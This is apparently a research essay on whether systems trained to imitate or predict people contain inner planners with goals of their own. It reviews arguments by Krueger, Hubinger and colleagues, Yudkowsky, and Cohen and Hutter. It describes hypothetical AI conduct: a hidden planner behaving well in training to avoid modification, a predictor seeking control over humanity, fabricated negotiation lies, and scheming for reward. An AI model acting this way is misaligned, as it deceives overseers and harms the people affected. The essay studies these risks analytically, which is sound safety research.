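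The problem that Méloux and colleagues found doesn't affect claims that don't require a unique explanation. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 recurrent networks learned to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 were always right. The smallest group of units that carried this information had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. For each of the 29 networks with a group of two or three, the claim "some group of at most three units carries the answer" is true even if several groups do. The researchers also tested similar claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of 223. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether some group of units in a predictor carries the value of a future position, but that claim would be weaker than the claim that the predictor searches.

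### Comparing two networks without explaining either

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva first make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then measure how similar two networks' internal representations are by checking how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's. If the two original networks use the same algorithm, each should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network.

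Their score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose they make 200 comparisons, 100 for each network. Congruity is 0 if a network's own variant is the more similar one in all 200 comparisons, 0.5 if this happens in 150, and 1 if it happens in 100, as we would expect by chance.

They tried this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and turned each program into 100 different transformers. Congruity was high between transformers from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore seems to capture degrees of similarity as well as exact matches, which would help decide whether two algorithms are of the same kind.

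The results for language models were less clear. Earlier research had found that two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different circuits to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But some of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

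Researchers could apply this method to a predictor whose agent is a known program. They could turn a three-step planner into a transformer, train a second network on its choices and measure the congruity between the two networks. To make the variants, they would still need to know which parts of each network matter for the task. They would also need to include heuristic-based networks as a comparison, since these would have to represent some of the same things as the planner.

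### What would count as finding the agent's algorithm

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a stated range of inputs. To show that a predictor has algorithmic fidelity, we would need an explanation of the predictor that is faithful in the second way and also describes the agent.

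The halving rule is a simple example. For a reward of 5 in four steps, the heuristic version multiplies 5 by 0.0625 and gets 0.31, without computing any intermediate values. The search version works back from the reward one step at a time, halving it to 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31. We can't tell from a network's predictions which version it has learned, but if it is the search version, we should be able to find the 1.25 inside the network and replace it with 8. Two more halvings would turn the 8 into 2, which is more than the immediate reward of 1, so the prediction should change from taking the 1 to waiting.

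Many explanations can pass a few tests, so one successful change would not be enough. The network would have to respond as the search predicts when we change each intermediate value, on many different problems, and in ways that rival explanations don't predict.

The mistakes would also need the same cause. If a predictor runs the three-step agent's algorithm, the 5 should be missing from its total for waiting, and it should predict waiting if we extend its search by one step. A predictor that includes the 5 and then discards it in a later layer would make the right prediction by a different process.

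All this assumes that we know the agent's algorithm, and we don't know the one people use. For people, researchers could at best show that a predictor matches an independently supported model of human thinking. One such model is van Opheusden and colleagues' search model of four-in-a-row, which partly predicted where players looked and how long they took. Even a perfect match with that model would leave open whether the players themselves think that way.

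## What each answer implies for inner optimizers

A predictor of people could reproduce their mistakes with or without a planner inside it. If it contains a planner, its safety depends on what that planner aims for and on how the predictor behaves in unfamiliar situations.

### Krueger's argument

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitation could produce a dangerous planner by accident:

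1. A flexible model with a simplicity bias (a tendency to prefer simpler functions among those that fit the data) learns to imitate human decisions. It should end up with a good approximation of the process behind them.
2. That process includes planning.
3. The model won't learn exactly the right process.
4. It might therefore contain a planner whose goals differ from people's. Such a planner would probably seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources, and could be dangerous.

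In Krueger's example, a person plans a limited number of steps ahead, or has a limit on how much she can value any outcome, and the model learns her planning without the limit. For instance, a woman might stop working once she has enough money to retire, but a version of her without that limit would always have a reason to get more. The argument applies to any agent, human or not, whose decisions come from planning over a long horizon.

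Krueger gives several reasons why he might be wrong. People may rely on information the model never sees, in which case the best way to predict them could be very different from how they think. Small errors in the imitation may be harmless. Developers could also restrict training to models that can't plan. He says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

The training experiments count against the first step, since neither the chess transformer nor Stanton's students became faithful copies of their teachers. But Krueger's conclusion could be true even if the first step is false, because a dangerous planner doesn't have to work the way a person does.

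### Other reasons to expect a planner

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term mesa-optimizer. They point out that the work of finding good actions can happen at two different times. Training can do it in advance by tuning heuristics, or it can produce a model that searches whenever a new situation comes up. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. If training has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations that all need different behavior, and a model that can do *x* bits of search costs *f*(*x*) bits to find, each situation gets

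(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose training has 1,000 bits available, and a model that can do 5 bits of search uses 200 of them. With 10 situations, pure heuristics get 100 bits per situation and the searching model gets only 85 (80 from training and 5 from search). With 1,000 situations, heuristics get 1 bit per situation and the searching model gets 5.8. In this example, the searching model does better whenever there are more than 40 situations.

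Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The model is also about choosing good actions, while a predictor benefits from search only if search improves its predictions. We don't yet have good evidence that search improves predictions of most chess players' moves.

Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short descriptions to also favor mesa-optimizers, because one short search procedure can cover a huge number of situations. They expect pressure for speed to work against mesa-optimizers, since searching takes time and a network can apply a ready-made heuristic in a few layers. Training a network involves both pressures, and nobody knows in general which is stronger.

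They claim that a system able to reason about people's planning can probably use the same machinery to plan for itself. For example, a chess predictor that works out which of a player's moves leads to checkmate has most of what it needs to choose good moves itself.

Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, has made a similar claim about simulating human reasoning. Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that planning machinery is not enough, because it also needs a goal, a set of available actions, a model of their effects, and something to carry out the plan it returns. If a predictor works out how a person would get computers manufactured by sending emails, it has predicted the emails but not sent them.

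This is a good reply for a system that only makes forecasts. If someone connects the predictor to an email account and has it act on its predictions, it will send the emails it predicts. Those should still be roughly what the person would have sent, unless the planner inside the predictor has learned something else.

### Four predictors that make the same mistakes

The agent that looks three steps ahead shows how the possibilities differ. Suppose the training data contains its choices between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 5 after one, two, four or five steps. It waits for the 5 at the two shorter delays and wrongly takes the 1 at the two longer ones. Four different predictors match all of these choices:

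- A copy searches three steps ahead, as the agent does.
- A mistaken planner searches any number of steps ahead, but halves each reward for every step of delay.
- A surrogate puts the size and delay of the reward into the halving formula and doesn't search.
- A stronger reasoner can find the best plan at any distance. It has worked out that the agent looks only three steps ahead, and it predicts what such an agent would do.

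They disagree about problems that were not in the training data:

| Predictor | 5 after three steps | 100 after five steps | Mesa-optimizer? | Whose goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Waits | Takes the 1 | Yes | The agent's |
| Mistaken planner | Takes the 1 | Waits | Yes | A distorted version of the agent's |
| Surrogate | Takes the 1 | Waits | No | None of its own |
| Stronger reasoner | Waits | Takes the 1 | Yes, if it plans how to predict | Accurate prediction, or another goal that accurate prediction served during training |

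If every reward in the training data had been at most three steps away, the agent would have made no mistakes, and a planner with no horizon and no discounting would have matched its choices perfectly. The agent's wrong choices when rewards were four and five steps away rule that planner out. So the more mistakes from shortsightedness the data contains, the less likely a predictor is to miss the human limit altogether, as in Krueger's example.

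But those mistakes don't rule out the mistaken planner. It looks shortsighted when the rewards are small, but it would wait 19 steps for a reward of a million that the agent would ignore. This is close to what Krueger fears, and it happens even though the planner reproduces every mistake in its training data.

The copy is the least worrying of the four, but it has the agent's flaws as well as its goals. A copy of a person might behave badly in a situation no person has faced, such as working for a thousand years or having power over millions of other copies. It might also keep learning after training, as Laskin's transformer did. As Armstrong and Mindermann proved, we couldn't determine its goal from its choices alone.

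Even the right algorithm can fail if it lacks the agent's information. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes a trader who knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall and therefore always makes a profit. A model that sees only the trades and their results correctly learns that a profit follows every trade. If someone then has the model trade, it buys and sells at random because it doesn't know what the stock will do. It loses money half the time but always predicts a profit, because it treats its own trade as evidence of what an informed trader must have known.

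The mistaken planner and the surrogate make identical predictions in the table, but they would fail differently in a new kind of problem. If the reward is hidden in a maze, the planner can explore possible routes and find it, but the surrogate has nothing to put into its formula unless someone supplies the reward's size and delay.

Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about systems that stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If its goal is to reach red things, in a maze with blue doors it will skillfully find its way to some other red object.

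A surrogate is more likely to become incompetent. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. If so, rare tasks should be harder for language models than for people, and a model that plays chess well might do badly at a version with slightly different rules. A model that fails this way can still cause accidents, but it is less likely to find a clever way to achieve a harmful goal.

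### A predictor that reasons better than the person

Yudkowsky argues that predicting people can be harder than being one of them. Suppose someone multiplies 89 by 97 and writes down the product, 8,633, followed by the two factors. She only has to multiply, but a predictor that has read only the product has to factor it to predict what she writes next. For numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this.

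Ordinary text poses similar problems. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph, while the model makes one pass through its layers for each word. Predicting which mistake someone will make can also require understanding the problem better than they do. Yudkowsky would therefore be surprised if a system trained to predict such text ended up thinking the way humans do.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that training could in principle produce a predictor far smarter than people. But he thinks the difficulty of perfect prediction is little evidence about a model that is nowhere near perfect. He imagines a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but someone who wins a third of the games could be choosing at random.

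A predictor also has limited computation and would waste it by using much of it on a person's random slips. Her systematic mistakes are more worth predicting, and reproducing the process that causes them may take the least computation. If so, the need to predict those mistakes would favor a copy of that process over a stronger reasoner.

Christiano then asks whether a model's most useful reasoning happens while working out what a person would say, or in the steps it predicts the person would write. We could have a model predict the outcome of a news story directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that are useful to people. If the direct prediction is better, the model has knowledge that the imitated person lacks. Christiano expects each approach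 to do better in some ways.

Whether a model predicts human answers through human-like steps or by understanding the problem first matters for safety. An ability that works through human-like steps is easier to inspect and less useful without them. A model that understands the problem first has an ability that further training could direct toward something else. A chess predictor would have such an ability if it found the refutation of a blunder and then suppressed it to predict the blunder.

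A stronger reasoner could also be dangerous because of how it pursues accurate prediction. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that very good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that these decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. Control over humanity and its resources would help with that goal, as with most others, so the part of the system that makes the decisions would try to get control.

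They reply that this part has only ever observed its decisions affecting the computation that leads to the next prediction. It may contain a lot of information about the outside world, because it has to predict people who live there. But the simplest model of its own actions is that they affect only that computation, and nothing that happens after a prediction can make that prediction more accurate.

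This argument is fairly persuasive for a system that learns from a fixed set of records. It is less persuasive once people act on the system's predictions and train it further on the results, because the effects of its decisions then show up in its later training data.

### Whether a good imitator could cause a catastrophe

Cohen and Hutter's main argument doesn't depend on what is inside the imitator. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator should not make such a basic mistake.

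They interpret Krueger as arguing that "achieve this goal optimally" is often simpler than "achieve this goal as a human would", so the model may learn the simpler version. But if the optimal way to achieve a goal is to take over the world first, nobody in the training data has acted optimally, not even a person who spends hours polishing a paragraph.

Even if people did behave optimally in a few contexts, a model that imitated people in general but planned optimally in those contexts would be more complicated than one that imitated people everywhere. Cohen and Hutter also argue that if a small change to a model would make it fit better, training would probably make that change.

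The last of these points is doubtful, because Stanton's networks got stuck even though a perfect copy of the teacher existed. Krueger has raised a related concern in discussion, suggesting that a network might discover planning as one large improvement and only later learn the limits of human planning. The network could then be dangerous for a while during training, even if the finished model would be safe.

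Even if a model is advanced enough to imitate people well, we may not have tested it enough to know that it does. The mistaken planner is indistinguishable from the agent on the training data but behaves differently when the reward is 100. Cohen and Hutter could fairly reply that it isn't a good imitation, but we would have to know that before using it, and average log loss would barely reflect a difference that appears only in rare situations.

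Hubinger and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a planner with its own goal behaves well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues that goal afterward. Cohen and Hutter consider a version of this in a network trained to imitate people. To imitate them well, the network would still need a part that computes what a person would do. The planner's only useful role during training would be to approve that part's output, which a fixed "yes" would do equally well. They expect training to gradually remove the planner or repurpose it to improve the predictions.

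They accept that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated if the hidden planner shares weights with the imitating part. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve systems trained on rewards, so applying the argument to imitation requires further assumptions.

### Asking for help when models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a way to use an imitator without first knowing which algorithm is right. The imitator keeps a list of possible models of a person and updates each one's probability as it watches her choose. When it has to act, it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks her to choose.

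Suppose two models are plausible. One assigns a 90% probability to waiting and 10% to taking the 1, while the other assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator then waits with probability 60%, takes the 1 with probability 10%, and asks with the remaining 30%.

If the plausible models were the three-step planner and the halving rule, the imitator would take the 1 without asking when the alternative was 5 after five steps, because both models predict that choice. It would always ask when the alternative was 100 after five steps, because the two models disagree completely. So this method can make a surrogate process safe to use, as long as one of the plausible models still matches the agent's real behavior.

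A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. If the correct model starts with probability *w*, the chance that it ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/*w*. The imitator also asks less and less often over time, because

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ number of actions × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12)

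Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which an assistant recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible models of the human expert. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator requested help an average of 487 times per run (about 4% of the recommendations it had to make). Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped fitting their tastes, but none did in any run.

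The imitator did far better than the theory guarantees. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the limit in the formula is more than 10⁴², so it doesn't explain why the imitator asked so rarely in a run of 32,768 steps. Because α has to be smaller than *w*, the limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/*w*. If the correct model is ten times less probable at the start, the limit can be 10,000 times higher.

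Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This type of guarantee would matter for a catastrophe, but it is very weak in practice. With the same α, it puts no useful limit on the probability of an event that the person would cause only one time in a billion.

The largest obstacle is that the list must include the correct model from the beginning. Cohen and colleagues say this is unrealistic in many settings, because no computational model will match a real person exactly. Ordinary training also produces only one network, so there are no other models' predictions to compare with its own. Developers could train several networks and have the system request help when their predictions differ, but networks trained in similar ways might all make the same mistake.

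### Whether a surrogate is reassuring

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that today's language models are mostly surrogates. It describes a model as an enormous collection of short computations, or circuits, with a quick way to select which ones to use. Each circuit is too shallow to do much planning, but the model can combine them.

The post's author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would be relentless optimizers, but thinks they aren't. In the author's view, the models tend to try one strategy after another instead of using a failure to work out a better plan, and their misbehavior seems opportunistic rather than part of a longer scheme. These are impressions of particular models, not measurements, so they are weak evidence about newer ones.

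If the theory is right, developers might be able to make a model safe by finding and suppressing its bad circuits. The author guesses that a trillion-parameter model has fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all of them, but calls this extremely speculative.

The main difficulty, which the author acknowledges, is that language models can write out long chains of reasoning. One circuit could generate a plan, another could estimate its result, and a third could compare that result with the best one so far. If the model keeps notes and repeats these steps a thousand times, it is searching, even though no single pass through the network contains a planner. Someone replying to the post adds, more generally, that simple circuits, like logic gates, can form almost any program.

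A model that writes out a search doesn't necessarily use it to choose, as the four-in-a-row experiments showed. But because it might, finding only heuristics in a single pass doesn't rule out a planner in the system as a whole.

Even a true surrogate can cause the same harm as a planner. An action affects people the same way whether the halving formula or the equivalent search produced it. Suppose a buyer invents a rival offer to get a better price. A predictor trained on many such negotiations could write the same lie without working out how it would affect the seller. The people who wrote the training data did the planning, and under Garrabrant's agent-structure conjecture, the agent can be located in them, among other places.

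A surrogate is less of a threat than a planner when the situation changes. If the seller responds in a way that nobody in the data has, a planner can look for another way to reach its goal, while a surrogate may produce something irrelevant. The surrogate's most dangerous behavior is therefore likely to resemble something people have already done. This is some reassurance about novel schemes, but much less about fraud, manipulation or anything else common in the training data.

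A surrogate is not a mesa-optimizer, because it doesn't search. But Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately concerned about systems that push the world toward a harmful goal, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Training on results as well as imitation

All these arguments concern systems trained only to predict. The leading language models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results such as a correct answer or a response that people prefer. Cohen and Hutter think the danger is much greater with reinforcement learning, because developers use it to make systems as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. They would regulate long-term planning agents much more strictly than imitators.

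A card game from Douglas and colleagues shows how feedback can change a predictor. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so the best strategy is to choose diamonds every time. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they need two more diamonds and usually fail to choose them. Among the players who win, two thirds started with a heart. If we ask the model to play like a winner, it will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time. It predicts its data perfectly, but it chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random.

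Now suppose we train the model on its own games and again ask it to play like a winner. Its later choices after a diamond are already perfect, so starting with a diamond now looks better than it did before. Repeating this gives the following results:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model asked to play like a winner | 33% | 67% |
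| After one round on its own games | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that play becomes optimal in the limit. No player in the original data was planning, and the model could store its strategy as a short table of probabilities. Yet it comes to act as if it were planning to win, because of how we selected its games and reused them for training. The same process removes the traders' type of error, since the training data includes what happens after the model's own actions.

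Reinforcement learning for language models is more complicated than this, but it can likewise add goal-directed behavior that was not in the human data. If a leading model schemes to get a higher score, we can't conclude that it learned to scheme by imitating people. If it behaves well, that is little evidence that imitation is safe, because later training may have suppressed bad behavior that imitation produced.
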